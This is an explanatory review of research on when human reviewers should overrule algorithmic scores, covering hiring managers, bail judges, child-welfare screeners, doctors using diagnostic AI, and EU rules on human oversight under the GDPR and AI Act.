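*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, working paper 2015, journal version 2018) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. They encouraged hiring managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. New workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days, so the researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the person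 stayed.

Employees hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer than those hired without it. The researchers could compare the two groups because locations adopted the test at different times. They then examined about 91,000 later hires by 445 managers, counting an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made with the applicants they had.

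The more often managers overruled the hiring test, the sooner their hires left. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an override rate one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points) went with stays about 6 percent shorter. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have hired people who stayed longer.

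Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, but managers passed over some applicants and then hired them in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. Passed-over greens stayed 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that difference could be due to chance. The comparison leaves out applicants whom managers never hired and may have had better reasons to reject.

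The data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The main result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely.

Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. They had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of hires. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. The estimated difference was slightly negative and could be zero.

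These results show that mistakes or personal preferences influenced the exceptions, but not that every exception was wrong. A manager who makes ten well-informed exceptions and twenty bad ones will have worse hires on average, but banning exceptions would also prevent the ten good ones. The managers in this study generally did not supervise the people they hired, which limited their chances to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues add that a manager's own impressions may be more useful when hiring for more complex jobs.

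### Bail judges and an algorithm with the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, the judge received two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention only for people with the highest new-arrest score. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release, 54 percent of its recommendations to detain, and 18 percent of its recommendations overall.

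The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes their performance easier to measure. Judges still differ in how many people they are willing to release, so the researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. A strict judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does gets the same rate as the algorithm, so the rates differ only if the judge disagrees with it about who is risky.

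Angelova and colleagues estimated the unseen outcomes using the court's rota, which assigns defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so their results indicate how risky that whole group is, including people a stricter judge would have detained. The researchers fitted a line to the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. Without this extrapolation, the records would be consistent with anywhere from none to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

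An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 percent of its usual level. An estimated 95 percent did worse than a more sophisticated algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released defendants at random. This figure is much less certain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 97 percent. It depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9 percent of those the judges did release. If both figures are right, the defendants the judges jailed were less risky on average than those they released. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the judges may have done slightly better than chance.

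The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so they don't seem to depend on which kinds judges care about most. The less accurate judges also didn't seem to be sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, since those who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to have smaller gaps between their release rates for white and non-white defendants of equal risk.

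Bail judges also respond to pressures unrelated to what they know about a defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a study in Kentucky, where judges changed their bail decisions when they received recommendations as well as risk predictions, although the predictions stayed the same. That study, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge can expect from certain decisions.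 For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the person reoffends. How often judges override the algorithm is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how much they know.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10 percent of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. Individual results were too noisy to identify them reliably, so the researchers split all the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contained the rest, probably including some who also did worse. The stronger group's misconduct rate was still 1.5 points below the algorithm's on average, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above.

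The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts it relies on in much the same way. Experience, gender and political party did not predict which group a judge belonged to, although former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignores. Most of it came from the report that contained the scores rather than from an impression of the defendant, since judges in this city usually decide before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes. The report showed, for instance, whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone, and whether a court officer thought the person was a threat to someone. The weaker judges gave too much weight to a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predict little, and too little to the officers' warnings, which predict more.

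The weaker group also reacted to events that had no bearing on the defendant. After these judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger group's rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger group reported giving more weight than the weaker group to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

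The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, and less often set monetary bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, part of these judges' advantage may come from helping defendants rather than from predicting their behaviour better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, treats the evidence about these judges as only suggestive because the study covers so few of them. The explanation for their success is less certain than the finding that most judges did worse.

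### Screeners who saw more than a faulty score

At a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool flags the case, and a screener who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

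A technical fault caused the tool to read some facts about families as zero, so it displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports that screeners were free to accept or reject. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 percent for investigation if the score should have been higher and about 30 percent if not.

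Later events suggest that the screeners were right to overrule the scores. After investigators visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of other families with scores in the same range. Nobody knows what investigators would have found if they had also visited the families the screeners ruled out.

Screeners were less successful when scores were too high. They declined to investigate 43 percent of the cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, compared with 34 percent of all flagged cases, so they distinguished wrong flags from right ones only weakly.

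The screeners had information that the displayed score did not reflect. They had the call itself, which the tool does not use, and the county's own records, which still held the correct values for facts the tool had read as zero. Suppose a family has been the subject of four earlier reports and the tool counts none. It may display a 12 when the score should be 18, but a screener who opens the file will see all four. The screeners had also learned to read these records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well.

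Screeners may have produced this pattern without noticing any errors, because those who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. After the tool was introduced, the share of cases investigated among those that qualified for a flag rose from 58 to 71 percent, so screeners did not ignore it completely.

The fault also did not affect families at random. In a longer paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared cases that should have had the same score. The odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher when the tool had displayed too low a number. A lower number is unlikely to have made screeners more worried, so these families probably differed in other ways, which could explain part of the gap between 60 and 30 percent. They also found a little automation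 bias. When a flag should have appeared but did not, the odds of an investigation were about a fifth lower, other things being equal.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of social workers could see a similar score for some households, chosen at random, but not for others. The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

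The teams did this without investigating more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. The score summarised a family's history and left out the current allegation. A child with no history needs an investigation if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, while a child with a long history does not need one if the new complaint falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that having the history in one number helped them focus on the allegation and on recent changes in the family.

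The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. No group let the score decide alone, which would have been legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills could only calculate that the score alone would probably have done worse than the teams using it. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, describes a trial in Northampton County that also did not test the score alone. Across 4,752 referrals, showing supervisors a score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both trials are good evidence for giving professionals a score, but weaker evidence for letting them overrule it.

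*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's screeners had the same habit, it would have kept wrong scores of 11 to 15 from misleading them, even if they never suspected a fault.

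### When private knowledge justifies an override

The child-welfare screeners seem to have gained more from their extra information than most of the judges did, perhaps because of the kind of information it was. The screeners had the allegation of abuse, which is the main reason to investigate a family, and county records with the correct values for the tool's inputs. The judges had a few additional facts, several of which predicted little. Relevant information was also not enough by itself, because the stronger and weaker judges received the same kind of report and used it differently.

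A reviewer therefore has a good case for resisting a score if they can point to a fact that it leaves out or gets wrong, and if that fact has proved informative in earlier cases. Four earlier reports in a family's file would meet this standard, but a feeling that something is wrong would not, at least until someone has checked how often such feelings are right. The case for an override may weaken over time, because an organisation can add a useful fact to the model once it knows about it, as Angelova and colleagues suggest doing with the information that skilled judges use. But a better model would not have solved the problem in Allegheny County, where the tool was receiving the wrong facts, so reviewers still need to see the original records.

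An aim left out of the score can also justify an override, provided the organisation shares it. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which store managers improved on automated stock orders by allowing for the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the software left out. A judge's wish to be re-elected is also left out of the score, but it gives the defendant no reason to accept the override.

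A serious objection to relying on average results is that they hide the few reviewers worth listening to. A court that bound every judge to the algorithm would lose what the best ones add. As a rough estimate, the figures for the two groups of judges imply that the stronger group heard about a fifth of the cases, so its discretion lowered the overall misconduct rate by about 0.3 points, while the weaker group's raised it by about 2.7. Letting every judge override the algorithm to keep the contribution of the best would therefore do about eight times as much harm as good. The true gap between the groups may be smaller, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results they then compared.

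Letting only the stronger judges override the algorithm would be better than letting all or none of them do so, but the court would first have to identify them. The average judge in the study heard about 600 cases in three and a half years and released about 500 people. With that many releases, a misconduct rate of 16 percent is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, twice the stronger group's average advantage over the algorithm. Still, when the researchers used the first half of each judge's cases to predict the second, a predicted gap of one point between a judge and the algorithm corresponded to an actual gap of about 0.7 points. A court could use these records to decide which judges to watch more closely, but it could not be confident about any one of them.

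Evaluating the reasons for overrides would require less data about each judge. The 62 judges made about 6,800 overrides in total. If they had recorded a reason for each one, the court could have pooled all the overrides made for the same reason, such as a missing telephone number, and used the researchers' method to estimate whether they improved decisions. It could then tell every judge which reasons had proved sound, even where the law requires a judge to make the final decision.

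## Doctors working with diagnostic AI that is sometimes wrong

The child-welfare screeners could check a faulty score against the county's records. Doctors reviewing a diagnostic AI often have no second source, because the AI analysed the same scan or recording they are examining. They can catch its mistakes only by reading that evidence better than it did, or by noticing that its answers have stopped making sense.

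### An AI that stopped working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI begins to fail. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each one. All of them read beforehand that the AI had been right 96 percent of the time in validation tests.

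The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand, so they controlled how often the AI was right. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last set, they also paired each sound with the on-screen picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

With the AI's help, participants classified 81.5 percent of the first ten recordings correctly, compared with the AI's 90 percent. In the second and third sets, they were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60 and 50 percent, but less accurate than participants were unaided. In the last set, their accuracy was 58.3 percent, again below the unaided level. The researchers measured unaided accuracy in half of the participants, and it did not change significantly from set to set, so harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline.

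The same people both rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. In the first set, they must have rejected at least 9.5 percent of the AI's correct answers, even if they missed its one mistake every time. In the last set, every recommendation was wrong, and they agreed with 41.7 percent of them.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. The researchers did not tell participants the correct answers, so apart from the mismatched pictures, their main clue was how often they disagreed with the AI. More frequent disagreement could have meant that either the AI's performance or their own was getting worse.

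### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One proposed remedy for automation bias is cognitive forcing, which in this experiment meant that doctors had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to work this way and let them change their answer after seeing the recommendation. The other half saw the recommendation first.

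Judging first did not produce the expected improvement in overall accuracy. In the last set, people who judged first were right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, a gap of this size in a single set could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that cognitive forcing does harm.

This may be because the disagreements led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI, as Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest. Among participants who judged first, confidence in their initial answers fell as the AI got worse, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Trust in the AI fell more slowly. Anyone who believed the 96 percent figure had good reason to doubt themselves, since a student who disagrees with a nearly perfect system is probably wrong. The participants' mistake was to keep relying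 on that figure after it was no longer accurate.

Other research suggests that the timing of the AI's advice matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view. These findings are compatible, because a doctor who judges first has an independent answer to compare with the AI's but still needs a way to decide which to believe.

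Participants in the heart-sound experiment had no patient to examine and no other test results, which made their task harder than ordinary practice. But they also had no competing duties, and the AI's accuracy fell from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases. Few real systems decline that sharply, and a slower or patchier decline would probably be harder to notice. More than a third of the participants were still students, but controlling for work experience did not change the results.

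### Good advice rejected and bad advice accepted

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made more difference. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

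| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did not follow about a fifth of the correct suggestions. The very experienced readers differed from the others mainly in how often they rated a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion. Someone who copied every suggestion would have rated 70 percent of the last 40 mammograms correctly. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers would have rated about 62 percent of those 40 correctly, and the very experienced readers about 71 percent. Even the best group would barely have improved on a system that was wrong 30 percent of the time, and a real product would be wrong far less often.

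Cardiologists have also resisted correct diagnoses from an AI. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6 percent of the severe cases. The AI had assigned a high probability to every severe case, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they used it. Most of their errors involved patients with a smaller pressure difference across the valve than doctors expect in a severe case, and these errors persisted with the AI's help.

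The cardiologists read the scans faster and more consistently with the AI's help, but they could not treat every warning as proof, because the AI also flagged some patients with moderate narrowing. When the AI contradicted a sign they usually relied on, they probably trusted the sign.

A general change in trust would not fix both mistakes. Telling the cardiologists to trust the AI more might have helped them, but it would have harmed the people listening to heart sounds in the last set.

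### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

In principle, a doctor should be able to benefit from any informative prediction, even one that is often wrong. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines why this does not happen. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford and estimated the probability of various conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists could see an AI's predictions and whether they could see the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray.

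Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each estimate with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not significantly reduce their error.

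The average combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when they confidently ruled out a condition, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped when radiologists were unsure, but did harm when radiologists had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a condition out.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses odds, so a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In the model,

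log(final odds) = *d* × log(doctor's own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A doctor who combines the evidence correctly gives their own judgment and the AI's evidence each a weight of 1 (*b* = *d* = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists instead gave their own judgment a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

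Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 40 percent, while the AI puts it at 20 percent. The AI's figure is higher than the 10 percent for an average patient, and it raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. If the radiologist treats it as new evidence and gives it full weight, she multiplies her own odds by 2.25, and her estimate rises from 40 to 60 percent.

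But the AI's prediction already takes the shadow into account, and the AI usually gives patients with such a shadow a score above 20 percent. Its lower score for this patient is therefore mildly reassuring. Suppose that among past patients whom the radiologist rated at 40 percent and the AI at 20 percent, only 30 percent had the condition. She should then lower her estimate to 30 percent. If she instead gives her own evidence full weight and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, she raises her estimate to 45 percent, which is less accurate than her original 40 even though the AI's prediction was informative.

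Underweighting the AI's advice cannot by itself make a doctor's estimate worse, because a doctor who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the best estimate than before. Treating overlapping evidence as independent can send a doctor in the wrong direction, and underweighting then limits the damage. In the example, a radiologist who trusted the AI fully would have ended up at 60 percent instead of 45.

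Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' readings by how the AI's evidence would look to someone who treated it as independent. The average error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, strength not exaggerated | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, strength exaggerated | 52.4% | +0.032 |
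| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The radiologists did much better in a quarter of readings and slightly worse in the rest, so the average change was almost zero.

Only 16 percent of the participants who answered a closing survey considered the AI inaccurate, so open distrust doesn't seem to explain the low weight radiologists gave its predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalysed the radiologists' data alongside a new experiment, also found that people gave AI predictions too little weight. But the radiologists differed widely, and 48 percent of them improved with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy.

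### Giving each case to the doctor or the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining an AI's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital may do better by not asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best arrangement for one condition, a cloudy area in the lung, using the AI's prediction to decide who should read each X-ray. When the prediction strongly indicated that the condition was absent, the AI did better alone than radiologists who could see the prediction. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it. Showing radiologists the AI's output also slowed them by about 4 percent.

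The best arrangement also depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a radiologist's reading costs $10 and a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a missed case is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases and read most of those without the AI. Radiologists who combined the evidence perfectly would use the AI's predictions much more often, so Agarwal and colleagues see training radiologists as a possible alternative.

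This arrangement leaves radiologists the cases where their judgment adds most, but nobody reviews the cases that the AI decides alone. That is a serious weakness if the AI malfunctions as it did in the heart-sound experiment. The same AI's predictions determine which cases go to the radiologists, so if it were confident in its errors, they would not see those cases. A hospital would need some other way to detect the fault.

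Agarwal and colleagues also caution that radiologists might read X-rays differently if they knew the AI had found all their cases difficult. They add that the calculation treats one condition at a time, although a single X-ray may show several. If a hospital let the AI rule out a cloudy lung but sent the same image to a radiologist to check the heart, the radiologist could hardly avoid looking at both.

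### Comparing the pair with the doctor and with the AI

Whether an AI has helped a doctor depends on what their joint performance is compared with. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge needs to compare it with the doctor working alone, while one that could use either the doctor or the AI needs to compare it with whichever does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, made both comparisons across 106 experiments from medicine and other fields.

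| The combination compared with | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but when the AI outperformed them, the two together did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent and the two together with 69 percent. When the same researchers used bird photographs, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

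Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to rely on their own judgment. The heart-sound experiment shows that skill is not always enough. Participants were able to outperform the failing AI, but they believed it was far more accurate than it was.

The radiologists also gained less from the AI than the average experiment would suggest. They did not perform significantly better with it than alone, even though it was better than most of them. Being a professional does not seem to protect people from this problem, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference either.

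The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they involved much weaker AI than doctors can use now. If people respond to better systems in the same way, more experiments would fall into the bottom row of the table. Humans made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but could easily be due to chance, so they offer little support for dividing the work as Agarwal and colleagues recommend.

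The way researchers ran the experiments may partly explain the poor results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, later reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Without that feedback, people working with AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.17 standard deviations. With feedback they tended to do better, by 0.12, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

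The difference between studies with and without feedback was larger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. This may be because explanations help only if people can find out when to believe them. However, none of the experiments randomly varied whether people received feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Doctors may also find it hard to get such feedback. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could have learned the answer after every recording, but a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a patient had cancer, and may never hear about patients who went elsewhere.

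### After months of working with AI

Doctors change as they get used to a system, and experiments that last an hour or two cannot show how. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12 percent by the second year. Some still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

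The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. Rejection rates alone cannot show which happened, because both would produce the same decline. Patient deaths did not change, which is some reassurance, but a modest increase in wrong diagnoses might not affect death rates enough to be noticed. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

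Doctors who rely on a system may also lose the skill they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, the doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. From late 2021, an AI marked suspected growths on the screen on some days and was switched off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

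Before the endoscopists started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After they had started using it, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 people. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

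This was an observational study with no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* reports that Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Heavier workload is another possible explanation, since the endoscopists may have been more tired or hurried in the later period, which included 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those done with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one.

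In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the endoscopists had redirected their skills. If the AI reliably points out growths, a doctor may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing every part of the bowel wall. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites research in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when they used AI. A doctor who waits for the AI to mark something is unlikely to find growths the AI misses.

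Other evidence is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". Replying to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their own work offers hypotheses that trials still need to test.

They also point out that a loss of skill would make AI look better than it is. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28 percent of patients before they start using AI and in 30 percent with it, but once they are used to it, they find them in only 22 percent on days without it. A trial comparing days with and without AI would report a gain of eight percentage points, although the detection rate had risen only two points from where it started. On a day when the system failed, the rate would be six points lower than before the hospital bought it.

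## Officials who must review automated decisions under European law

A hospital can usually decide whether its doctors should check an AI's answers, but a European bank or public office often does not have that choice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts some decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 lists what the people overseeing certain AI systems must be able to do, although that part does not apply yet.

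### Article 22 and token review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side of the case and contest the result. Although the article describes a right, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treats it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

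Regulators do not accept that an organisation can escape the ban by paying someone to approve whatever the machine recommends. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities that issued guidance on the GDPR, wrote that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Green (2022) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the guidance calls for a reviewer who has the competence and authority to change the decision and who considers all the relevant information.

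The EDPS similarly considers a process to be in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, though it does not present this as a legal interpretation. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

It is harder to say how a regulator should recognise token review. According to Green, the Working Party and the British data protection regulator both warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The rate of agreement is a weak test by itself, because if a system is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99 percent of the time and someone who never opens a file agrees 100 percent of the time. The two reviewers differ in how they handle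 the 1 percent of cases that the system gets wrong. Reviewers who felt pressure to disagree more often would mostly override correct decisions.

In 2025, regulators were still working out when human involvement is meaningful. That year the Dutch data protection authority (AP) held a consultation on *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a set of tools for judging this. The document draws on guidelines, research, some court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff.

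### Who decides when a bank follows a score

The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how much each one counted, saying these were trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

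The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. It rejected the argument that Article 22 did not cover SCHUFA because SCHUFA only prepared a decision that someone else made. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low.

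The court looked at what determined the refusal rather than who issued it. In the economists' terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but the score had most of the real influence. The court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that refuses 95 percent of low scorers is probably covered, but one that refuses 70 percent may not be.

The bank's staff can rely heavily on a score without being careless. If it predicts missed payments well, a careful loan officer will also refuse nearly everyone with a low score. But the court had another reason for its ruling, which holds however accurate the score is. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank could not do so either, because lenders generally don't have that information.

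Under the ruling, this kind of scoring is illegal unless an exception applies. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because that law regulates how lenders use scores but not how companies produce them.

### What the AI Act will require of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess credit applicants, job candidates or claims for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces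 or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

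| High-risk systems | Date when Article 14 takes effect |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as credit, hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were on the market before the relevant date above | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Older systems in private use escape the rules unless their design changes significantly.

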